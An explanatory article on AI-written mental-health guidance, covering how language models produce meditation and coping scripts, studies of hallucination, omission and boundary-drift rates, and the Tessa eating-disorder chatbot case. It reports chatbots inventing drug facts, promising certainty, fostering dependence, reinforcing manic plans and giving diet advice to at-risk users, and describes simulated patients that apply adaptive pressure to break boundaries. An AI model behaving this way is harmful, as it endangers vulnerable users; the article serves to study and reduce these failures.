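# AI-written mental-health guidance: hallucination, format drift and expert-approved templates

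## What AI-written mental-health guidance is and how it can fail

AI-written mental-health guidance is text about a person's mood, symptoms, habits or treatment that a large language model writes for that person. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing how to continue a text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The guidance includes coping exercises, week-long self-care plans, answers to questions about symptoms and medication, and scripts for meditation and breathing. A script is the complete guidance for one session, such as a ten-minute meditation, which the user reads or hears. Some users get guidance by asking a general chatbot, and others use an app that a company or research group made for the purpose.

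People use AI for several kinds of mental-health help. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 11% had used AI to look up mental-health symptoms or conditions, 11% to get advice or coping skills, 10% to understand and compare treatments, 9% to talk through personal worries as they might with a companion, and 7% to help decide whether to see a professional.

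### From scripted replies to generated ones

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first well-known program of this kind, ELIZA, in 1966. It searched a typed message for keywords and turned them into open questions, much as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum opposed using chatbots to treat mental disorders, as Diel, Torous and colleagues recount in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026).

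Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). It led users through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Wysa was a similar product. Both began as rule-based chatbots, which deliver only lines that people wrote in advance and choose among them using rules or a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories). A clinician could read every line before any user did, but the chatbots were rigid. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, describe how such systems often struggled with long or emotionally rich messages, which frustrated users.

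Language models removed that limit. From 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, developers could build chatbots that compose a new reply to whatever the user types. Wysa moved to generating replies inside a fixed structure, which it calls "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". Woebot Health tested generative AI with guardrails in a trial (Campellone, 2025), but its commercial app appears to have stayed scripted until the company retired it on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of regulation (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). Golden and Aboujaoude also see it as a sign of a wider preference for generative systems. Both explanations could be true, but Darcy's is first-hand, while Golden and Aboujaoude infer theirs from the market.

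### How many people use it

KFF has the best figure for American adults, because its sample was nationally representative and its question covered a specific period. It found that 16% had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those aged 50 and over.

Young people's use of chatbots for mental-health advice is growing fast. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. In it, 19.2%, or about 8 million people nationally, had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 13.1% in the same team's 2024 survey, which used slightly different wording. In England, nearly 3% of adolescents in a survey had turned to chatbots for mental-health support,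 according to *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026). National habits may explain part of that gap, but the American survey asked a broad question and included people up to age 21.

Other sources report much higher figures, but most of these describe narrower groups. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51% of US adults use AI chatbots. If Gawel's share applied to them, about one in six US adults would have used AI for such help, which matches KFF's result. Other surveys recruit volunteers online or include only people who already have a condition. In one such sample of 499 US adults, 48.7% had used a language model for mental-health help (cited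 by Golden and Aboujaoude). *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives a range of 24% to 47% for general adult samples. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* puts the figure at about 37% of adults in Britain and 28% in an Australian community sample, but notes that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist.

Some of these users are in serious danger. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many users also have no one to catch a mistake. In KFF's poll, only 42% of those who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental-health professional, and 63.3% of the young users in the survey by McBain and colleagues had told nobody.

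### How a script is made

*StreAM* (Bennardo, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype for office workers that starts a short meditation when heart measurements suggest stress. Before work, the user picks one of three meditation styles, an imaginary place with a soundscape, and the gender and speed of the voice. The user can also add free-text notes, such as a story topic or people to include. The software copies these choices into blanks in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. A fast, cheap Google model then writes a segment of the meditation, and a text-to-speech service reads it aloud. A word limit keeps each segment to about 90 to 120 seconds. If the user is still stressed, the software requests another segment and includes its number so that the new text continues from the last.

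In this design, the text goes straight from the model to the voice. Ten university employees tried the prototype and rated it 5.7 out of 7 for personalisation and 6.5 for ease of understanding. None of the published ratings measured whether the text was correct. This gap is common in the field. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* (Bucher, Egger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of language models in mental health care and found little evaluation of safety or false output.

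Other systems run several model calls in sequence. *Tell Me* (Ahalpara, 2025) describes one in which the first call extracts emotions and worries from a conversation, the second turns them into a seven-day plan, and the third writes a guided meditation, which speech software converts into an MP3 file. The sample plan includes a 15-minute "worry time" at midday and no screens in the half-hour before bed. Such a chain can adapt closely to the user, but a misreading in the first call can affect everything after it. Ahalpara states that no licensed clinician had reviewed the system and that its plans and meditations had not been medically validated.

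### Why the same request gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose the script so far reads "Breathe in slowly for a count of". The model uses patterns learned in training to compute a probability for every possible next token. Ignoring the many unlikely tokens, the probabilities might be 70% for "four", 20% for "five" and 10% for "seven". The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

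A setting called temperature, written *T*, sharpens or flattens the draw. If the model gives candidate *i* the probability $p_i$, the software draws it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the proportions do not change. At 0.7, the value Ahalpara used for the planner, "four" rises from 70% to about 81% and "seven" falls from 10% to about 5%. As *T* approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time.

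Small chances of different wording add up over a whole script. Suppose a five-minute exercise has 100 places where the wording could vary, and the model picks the most likely word 95% of the time at each. The chance that it does so at all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so almost every run will differ from the most likely script somewhere. Most of those differences are harmless synonyms. But an early "seven" in place of "four" affects the rest of the script, because the model is then continuing a text about seven-count breathing.

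This procedure does not check sentences against the facts. Models produce many true statements because true statements are common in their training data. Where that data is thin or contradictory, the most likely continuation can be fluent but false. For example, a model generates a telephone number a few digits at a time. Each group of digits is plausible after the last, but the complete number may not belong to any crisis service. Lowering the temperature does not fix this, because it makes the model more likely to repeat the same sentence whether or not it is true. The setting also has no effect on some models that reason in steps before answering.

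### Four failures in one breathing exercise

A psychologist might approve a five-minute exercise in which the user settles into a chair for one minute, spends three minutes breathing in for four counts and out for six, and returns attention to the room in the last minute. The exercise includes an instruction to breathe normally if dizzy and ends with a crisis line number. An app might then use a model to write out this exercise every evening for a user who takes sertraline, an antidepressant.

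A hallucination is a false or invented statement in a model's output, and Diel and colleagues include incorrect health advice in the term. For example, the script one evening includes the false claims that slow breathing strengthens sertraline and that the user can therefore safely skip that night's dose.

An omission leaves out something that a competent adviser would have included. For example, every sentence may be true and the pacing right, but the instruction about dizziness is missing. A user who has never seen the approved version has no way to notice that it is missing.

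Format drift is an unintended change in a script's structure, length, terms or markup from one session to the next. By the second week the breathing part has grown to six minutes, "rounds" have become "cycles", and the model has put asterisks around words for emphasis, so the speech software reads the asterisks aloud. The content may still be sound, but a user who learned the exercise by ear must learn it again.

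Boundary drift occurs when, over a long conversation, a model gradually starts to make promises or take on roles that it should not. For example, a model that writes a script for a user each evening might open the first one with "Let's take five minutes to breathe." After a month of confiding messages in the same conversation, small changes have turned that opening into "I'll be here every night, and together we will heal your trauma."

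One fault can cause another. If format drift cuts the closing minute of a session, for example, the crisis number may be omitted with it. The four faults also need different tests. An expert can spot a hallucination by reading one script, but needs a list of required content to find an omission. Format drift shows only when someone compares several sessions, and boundary drift may take dozens of messages to appear. Testing single replies is easiest but catches only some of these faults. Even with such tests, Moore and colleagues, whose work Golden and Aboujaoude summarise, found that widely used models responded inappropriately to roughly one in five clinically sensitive prompts.

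### Ways to constrain the text

A template is a script or outline that experts write or approve and that a system uses to make individual scripts. It can combine fixed text, which the system must deliver as approved, with generated text, which the model writes for each user. In the breathing exercise, the dizziness instruction and the crisis number would be fixed, while the model could describe the beach or forest that the user likes to imagine.

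Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as several hundred approved breathing scripts. This makes the model more likely to follow the wording and structure of those examples.

Retrieval means looking up approved passages and putting them in the prompt before the model writes, so that a warning about medication can come from a leaflet instead of the model's training. The chat assistant in Ahalpara's system works similarly but uses public counselling datasets. It finds the three stored exchanges closest to the user's message and passes them to the model.

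An output check is a rule, a classifier or a second model that inspects a script before the user receives it. A simple rule could hold back any breathing script that lacks the crisis number, but judging whether a sentence about sertraline is true requires a more capable check.

Fine-tuning and retrieval make the model more likely to produce the right words, but it still generates each one by random sampling. Fixed text avoids this randomness, provided that ordinary software inserts it and the model never has to reproduce it.

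## How often the guidance is wrong, incomplete or oversteps its role

Researchers usually measure these faults by sending a model a set of messages and asking people to label the replies. The rate depends a good deal on how the messages are written, who labels the replies and whether the conversation continues past the first reply. For single answers to mental-health questions, two papers from overlapping teams report hallucination rates from 2% to 24%. In long conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing, models cross professional boundaries far more often than in a first reply.

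### Single answers to constructed questions

Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, counted hallucinations and omissions in the same set of answers. They built each question from the user's background, the clinical topic, the context and the tone, a scheme they call UTCO. The background could include up to three facts about the writer, such as an age group, a job status or the role of carer. The topic came from ten areas related to depression and anxiety. The context was a situation from the peer-support forums Reddit and HealingWell or from the team's own list of scenarios. The tone could include up to two of twelve labels, such as "hopeless" or "confused".

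Software drew a value for each part, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned the combination into a first-person message of at most 300 words. One draw might combine a carer, a question about medication, a missed dose during a trip and an anxious tone. GPT-4o also screened out nonsensical combinations, such as a retired person under 18, and experts reviewed the rest. This gave the team more control than collecting real messages would, because they could vary each part separately and check which ones were associated with failure.

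The team sent all 2,075 questions to Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Three annotators labelled each answer independently, and a senior group settled their disagreements. A hallucination was a clinically incorrect statement or an invented medical resource. An omission was missing clinical or safety content that one could reasonably expect, even if the user had not asked for it. For example, a warm and accurate answer to someone thinking about self-harm contains an omission if it gives no crisis contact.

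Ni and colleagues found hallucinations in 134 answers (6.5%) and omissions in 273 (13.2%). The rates varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Questions | Answers with a hallucination | Answers with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Living with anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Living with depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
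| Social life and relationships | 179 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Specific accompanying conditions | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Administrative and legal matters | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

(The topic counts add up to 2,062, thirteen short of the total, which is too small a gap to matter here.)

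Of the 163 answers to crisis questions, 59 (36%) left out something essential. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 29% to 44%, so even the low end is more than twice the overall omission rate. These answers also contained fewer hallucinations than average, so a developer who screened only for false statements would have concluded that crisis was one of the safer topics.

Medication's ranking as the topic with the highest hallucination rate is less certain, because its interval of about 7% to 16% includes the rates for finding care and for anxiety. The ranking is still plausible, since answers about medication contain many names, doses and interactions that a model can get wrong.

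Ni and colleagues call omission a silent failure because the user sees no false claim to question. They argue that evaluators should treat omissions as a main safety outcome in their own right, and their results support this, at least for this model.

### Which questions go wrong

The abstract of the UTCO study attributes failure mainly to "context and tone", but the study's analyses support one of these factors more strongly than the other.

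Ni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a question's features whether the answer would fail, then ranked the features by how much each one changed the prediction. Length and whether the context came from a real forum post ranked highest for both faults. A hopeless, anxious or confused tone also ranked high for omissions. A known weakness of such rankings is that they can attribute one feature's effect to another. If hopeless questions also tend to mention self-harm, for example, tone can rank high even when the subject is causing the omissions.

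To separate the effects of the four parts, the team used propensity score matching. To test tone, they used the other three parts to estimate how likely each question was to produce a failure. They then paired each failing question with a non-failing one that had nearly the same estimated risk, and dropped the failing questions that had no close match. If tone matters by itself, the failing questions should have tone labels such as "hopeless" more often than their matches do. The team repeated the procedure for the other three parts.

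Only features of the context differed between the pairs; tone labels, topics and facts about the user's background did not. In the 76 pairs for hallucinations, the questions that led to hallucinations were harder to read (a US school grade level of 12.7 against 10.1) and longer (21.9 words against 17.1). In the 135 pairs for omissions, the questions that led to omissions were also harder to read (12.4 against 9.7) and longer (21.6 words against 12.9). They also had more pronouns with an unclear reference, more subordinate clauses, more expressions of uncertainty and about twice the density of medical terms. The evidence that context matters is therefore fairly good, but only the ranking supports an effect of tone.

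Topic made no difference after matching, which seems odd because crisis questions had nearly three times the average omission rate. A likely reason is that the context features used for matching include the density of risk words. Matching on those would pair crisis questions largely with other crisis questions, leaving little difference in topic to find.

The result on user background is weak because each background fact appeared in very few questions. For example, only 1.9% identified the writer as a woman, so even if all 273 omission cases had been matched, only about five would have included that fact. Five cases are too few to show that the model serves every group equally well.

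Ni and colleagues conclude that long, complicated, real-life narratives are riskier than tidy test questions. That may be true, but the matched pairs differ in length by only five to nine words.

Finally, the team compared questions that led to faulty answers with nearly identical ones that were answered well, using GPT-4o to score how they differed. Only 61 of the hallucination cases and 66 of the omission cases had a close enough match. Vague wording scored highest for both faults. For example, "How long does depression last?" does not say whose depression or whether it means a single episode. Missing clinical details came second for hallucinations. Emotional load came second for omissions, which gives some indirect support to the idea that tone matters.

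These scores are not very reliable, though. Two human raters who checked a sample came within one point of each other 78% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the 62.5% expected if both had chosen at random.

### Labels, and newer models

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the UTCO study, found much lower rates in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. In their own dataset, 87 of 4,418 chatbot answers contained a hallucination (1.97%) and 124 of 3,368 contained an omission (3.68%). One of their illustrations of a hallucination is a recommendation of "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that does not exist, with an invented claim that over 80% of psychiatrists favour it.

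Part of the gap probably comes from the labelling rule. Hussain and colleagues required three annotators from different groups (clinicians, administrators, patients and carers) to agree unanimously, with a senior expert resolving disagreements. Such a strict rule tends to leave doubtful cases out of the count. The rate also depends on which answers are assessed. The same paper also uses a public dataset of 994 mental-health exchanges, in which 243 answers (24%) are labelled as containing hallucinations and 511 (51%) as containing omissions. A chatbot with a published rate of 2% is therefore not necessarily safer than one with a rate of 6.5%.

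People also disagree about which faults the guidance contains. Hussain and colleagues asked 233 people to find the faults and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a person finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. They removed everyone who scored below 0.2, and the remaining 55 people averaged 0.54. Licensed mental-health providers scored 0.43, patients 0.62 and the general public 0.67.

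The paper suggests that direct experience of mental-health problems gives patients and carers a useful perspective, but that does not explain why the general public did best. Only nine providers and fifteen members of the public remained after a filter removed three-quarters of the participants, so chance could account for much of the ranking. The practical difficulty is that when about one answer in fifty is faulty, a person who reads fifty may see one hallucination or none.

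Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and later models may well do better. The most comparable hallucination counts for recent models are for other illnesses. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* graded 24 answers from each of five models. GPT-5.4 Thinking had no hallucinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 had one each, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview had five and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nine.

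The difference between zero and nine is unlikely to be due to chance. The zero alone is weak evidence of a low rate, because a model with Llama's rate of 6.5% would still produce 24 clean answers in a row about one time in five. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, which concerns a hip disease, found the highest observed hallucination rate in ChatGPT-5.6-Sol and no hallucinations from Gemini 3.1 Pro in either English or Chinese, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI's model thus did better than Google's in one study and worse in the other, which is unsurprising with a few dozen answers per model.

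Such results also cannot be averaged into a general figure. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, gathered 21 sources, only five of which had tested anything. It did not pool them because they defined hallucination differently and measured different things.

Researchers have tested recent models on a narrower mental-health task, judging how urgently someone needs care. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.5% of the chatbots' verdicts on psychiatric emergencies were not urgent enough.

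### What a small rate means for a regular user

A rate of 6.5% per answer sounds low, but people who rely on guidance ask for it repeatedly. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of at least one hallucination in *n* answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At an error rate of 6.5% per answer, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent answers is 1 − 0.935^20, or about 74%. At the 1.97% rate that Hussain and colleagues found, the chance is about 33%. For omissions, at a rate of 13.2%, it is about 94%.

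The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one person tends to ask about the same few subjects in similar wording, and both subject and wording are correlated with failure. If half of all users ask about subjects with a hallucination rate of 2% and the other half about subjects with a rate of 11%, the average is still 6.5%. After 20 answers, though, about 33% of the lower-risk group and 90% of the higher-risk group would have seen at least one hallucination, or 62% of users overall. In the extreme case, 6.5% of users would get a false statement every time and everyone else would get none.

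At a hallucination rate of 6.5%, users who each receive twenty answers get an average of 1.3 hallucinated ones, whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated among a few people. This average is the safer figure for a developer to plan with. The distribution still affects harm, because a person who gets the same false claim about a drug ten times is more likely to act on it than any of ten people who each read it once.

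A long conversation can also raise the error rate, because the model bases each new reply partly on its earlier ones. A false statement in the third reply can reappear in the fourth with more detail.

These rates are for answers to questions. Neither team tested meditation or breathing scripts or looked for format drift. Hallucinations may be rarer in a breathing script, because it makes fewer factual claims than an answer about sertraline. Omissions may be no less common, because each evening's script has to include the same safety instructions.

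### Boundary drift under pressure

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how long a model takes to overstep. They used GPT-5.2 to write 50 patient profiles, each with a life story, a psychological weak point, a plan for raising the pressure over 20 turns and a list of replies that would count as a breach. GPT-5.2 then played these patients in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and xAI's Grok-3. A conversation ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

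The patients applied pressure in two ways. On a preset path, the patient followed the plan in the profile regardless of the chatbot's replies. Under adaptive pressure, GPT-5.2 checked each reply for signs of softening and targeted them in the next message. One patient, a 29-year-old father who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system, wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor and keep their talks off the record. Under adaptive pressure, Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed to a "nightly, strict, and confidential" arrangement, although it also said it could not send the first message or notice a missed check-in.

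Breaches occurred in 87.3% of conversations on the preset path and 88% under adaptive pressure, but they came much sooner under adaptive pressure. Among the conversations with a breach, the first one came at turn 9.21 on average on the preset path and at turn 4.64 under adaptive pressure. A tester who stops after five exchanges would therefore miss many of the breaches on the preset path. Under adaptive pressure, DeepSeek-Chat had the earliest average first breach, at turn 3.64, and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the latest, at turn 6.25.

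About half of the breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling a frightened person that they will definitely be fine. These made up 56.5% of breaches on the preset path and 48.5% under adaptive pressure. In 20.5% of all breaches the AI took on a professional role, and in 12.1% it used language that encouraged dependence or exclusivity. Direct medical advice was rarer.

Cheng and colleagues treat a promise of certainty as a serious fault, though it may look like the mildest of the four. They explain that in panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, reassurance brings brief relief but weakens the person's tolerance of uncertainty, so they soon need to ask again. A chatbot that is always available can provide reassurance without limit.

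Cheng and colleagues point out that their breach rates do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter breaches. The simulated patients' task was to produce a breach. One model, GPT-5.2, also wrote the breach criteria, played the patient, planned the pressure and judged the replies, so any error in where it places professional boundaries would affect the whole experiment. As a partial safeguard, the team checked the conversation logs for a random sample of 20 patients by hand. The difference in timing between the two kinds of pressure is more trustworthy than the overall rate, because the same judge and criteria applied to both.

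### Which users and which models

The same reply can be harmless to one person and harmful to another, so *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with different kinds of simulated users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and wanted one of six things, such as reassurance, agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. The 30 simulated users each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

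Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for a pattern they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which support that would suit most people reinforces the mechanism of a particular illness, and the user's next message prompts more of the same support. Each reply may look kind on its own. For example, someone in a manic phase might announce a plan to quit work and start a company. The chatbot encourages the plan, the user grows more confident, and the next message proposes putting all the family's savings into it.

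An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria) scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania and psychosis. They were lower for simulated users without any vulnerability, so the concerning behaviour did not simply reflect poor conversation in general. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong after the first turn and stayed that way, and some recovered. Cheng and colleagues stopped at the first breach, so they could not have seen a recovery.

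The two studies seem to conflict on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the lowest scores for users with the disorder and for users who sought reassurance, but in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, promises of certainty were the main breach for patients with the disorder. Different scoring methods may explain the conflict. Cheng and colleagues counted one absolute promise as a complete failure, whereas a judge with a ten-point scale can give the same sentence a low score. Which method is right depends on how much harm a single reassurance does, which neither study measured.

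Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores come from different judges, so the exact gap is uncertain.

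The team also compared the judge with 27 clinicians. Its scores correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41. So the judge is about as good as another clinician, on a question where clinicians often differ.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, make the most direct comparison between a first reply and a whole conversation. They wrote 1,058 scenarios in Chinese from 106 professional principles, covering matters such as confidentiality, autonomy and the limits of competence. Their simulated user had ten tactics, including claims of urgency, appeals to authority and calling the model the only one they could trust. Before each turn, the software tried several tactics on copies of the conversation and favoured those that had brought the model closest to a violation. The results for six of the nine models were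 as follows:

| Model | Violation in the first reply | Violation within 15 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| SoulChat | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor | 66.7% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5 had less than a third as many violations as Llama in the first reply and less than half as many over the whole conversation. However, its violation rate quadrupled once the user started pressing it.

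SoulChat and ChatCounselor, two chatbots trained for counselling, did worse than most of the general models. Both date from 2023, so their age may explain the poor results more than their training does. Either way, a label like "built for mental health" is no evidence that a model will stay within its role.

These figures don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the test searched for tactics that provoke them, which pushes the rates up. The violations include breaches of confidentiality and errors in psychological testing as well as boundary drift. Qwen3-32B both simulated the user and served as the judge, and it was also one of the models tested.

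Drift also appears in sessions with a set purpose. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports some kind of drift in 160 of 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults' care, and 37% of the episodes involved boundary drift. In most types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent somewhat past the midpoint. In the mental-health check-ins, it peaked at 20% of the assistant's turns, about three-quarters of the way through.

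### What happens with real users

Most of the research uses constructed messages or simulated patients. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies that tested general-purpose models on mental-health tasks. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing records, and only seven collected data as people used the model. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as generally low. They also excluded self-help outside clinical care, so their review provides little evidence about people who use an app alone at home.

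The August 2026 review of harms by Diel and colleagues does include such use. Of the 119 articles it covers, 32 are conceptual, and 12 of those discuss hallucination, making it one of the risks they mention most often. Measurements are much scarcer. Of the 29 studies on chatbots as mental-health support, 18 tested replies to prepared cases and two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

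Tests with prepared cases can understate or overstate the harm in real use. They usually start in a new chat, while real users have long histories and personal settings that affect the replies. Diel and colleagues note that quality declines after several messages in the same chat. But users may also recognise a bad answer and ignore it, and the one survey in this group suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Diel and colleagues found little or no research on how often hallucinations occur when people seek mental-health help, or on how they affect those people.

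## Deciding which words are fixed and which are generated

Nobody knows how often faulty guidance harms real users, so a developer has to decide in advance which mistakes the system must be unable to make. The developer has to make this decision for each sentence, because experts can approve fixed text in advance but not text the model has yet to write. Most systems mix fixed and generated text. The table lists designs from most to least controlled.

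| Design | What it prevents | What experts must do | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full script | Invented facts, lost warnings, format drift | Write every line and every branch | Lines that do not fit what the user typed; the experts' own mistakes |
| Retrieval of approved passages | Most invented facts on subjects in the library | Write the library and keep it current | The wrong passage; errors in rephrasing; questions outside the library |
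| Template with generated parts | Any change to the fixed sentences or their order | Write the fixed text and set limits for the gaps | Any fault inside the gaps |
| Expert strategy that the model words itself | Most skipped steps and aimless sessions | Define the steps, key questions and advice | A step at the wrong moment; errors in the wording |
| Free generation under a prompt | Only what the model avoids by following its instructions | Write and test the prompt, then review the output | All four faults |

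Retrieval is nearly as strict as a script if the software shows the retrieved passage word for word, but looser than a good template if the model rephrases it.

### Full scripts

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, had a scripted design in which people wrote every line in advance. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her team at Washington University in St. Louis worked on it for four years, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023). It led women at risk through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of thinness.

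*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when 2,409 people used the chatbot Tessa. When Tessa asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves, one answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When it asked for a small healthy-eating goal, another user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The team later replaced the congratulations with a neutral thank-you, which avoids praising fasting but still doesn't respond to it.

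A clinician who read only the script might have approved all of these replies. They went wrong because the writers had not expected the users' answers that came before. To find such mismatches, seven reviewers regularly read transcripts, covering more than 150,000 lines in up to 60 hours over six months. The team met for another eight hours to discuss solutions. This work improved the replies, and the reviewers found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 user comments.

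A meditation script is less prone to this fault than a chatbot because the listener does not type answers that could be misinterpreted. The script can still be wrong for the person, for example if it calls for breathing through the nose and the listener's nose is blocked.

Scripted chatbots also have better evidence of benefit than generative ones. A meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, found that rule-based chatbots had a modest effect on depressive symptoms, while studies of language-model chatbots were too small to provide robust evidence. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot in everyday use, although only among people who answered a survey.

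### What happened to Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had funded Tessa. In spring 2023 NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot as a prevention resource. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried it. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

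Cass, which operated Tessa, had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature the year before. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

Maxwell received ordinary weight-loss advice, which was dangerous because of who was asking. It would probably have passed a check for false statements. The researchers' original version could not have given this advice, because the specialists had never written such a line.

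Fixed text may have failed too. In October 2022, Tessa told Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, to choose fruit over an "unhealthy" snack such as chips. Rauws said this line was scripted, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added it to the script.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to deliver nuanced responses. Chan and colleagues also call their version a hybrid, but its algorithm only judged the tone of a message and then chose among lines that people had written. It could choose an unsuitable line but could not write a new one. The 2022 upgrade removed that limit. The experts who approve the text therefore also need a say over who can edit it later, and over any new feature that can write alongside it.

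### Approved passages

With retrieval, experts don't have to write a reply for every situation, but the developer has to decide what the chatbot does when no approved passage fits. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 generative systems, two of which handle this in different ways. Ana, a chatbot for caregivers, rephrases verified content when it finds a close enough match and otherwise lets the model converse without it. TeaBot, which helps users question negative thoughts, can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Ana's users get more answers, but the answers without an approved source are the most likely to contain an invented fact, so TeaBot's rule is safer for questions about medication.

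Rephrasing can also weaken a warning. If a leaflet reads "Do not stop taking this medicine without talking to your doctor", the model might turn it into "Talk to your doctor about stopping", which uses nearly the same words but no longer tells the reader not to stop on their own.

Experts can rate a reply highly without noticing that it departs from its source passage. *Mind Companion* (2026) describes a system that retrieves from therapeutic literature and monitors the conversation for danger. Eleven psychotherapists rated replies from GPT-5.2 above those of human therapists on every dimension, but those ratings may not reveal such departures.

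### Generated parts inside fixed exercises: the Woebot trial

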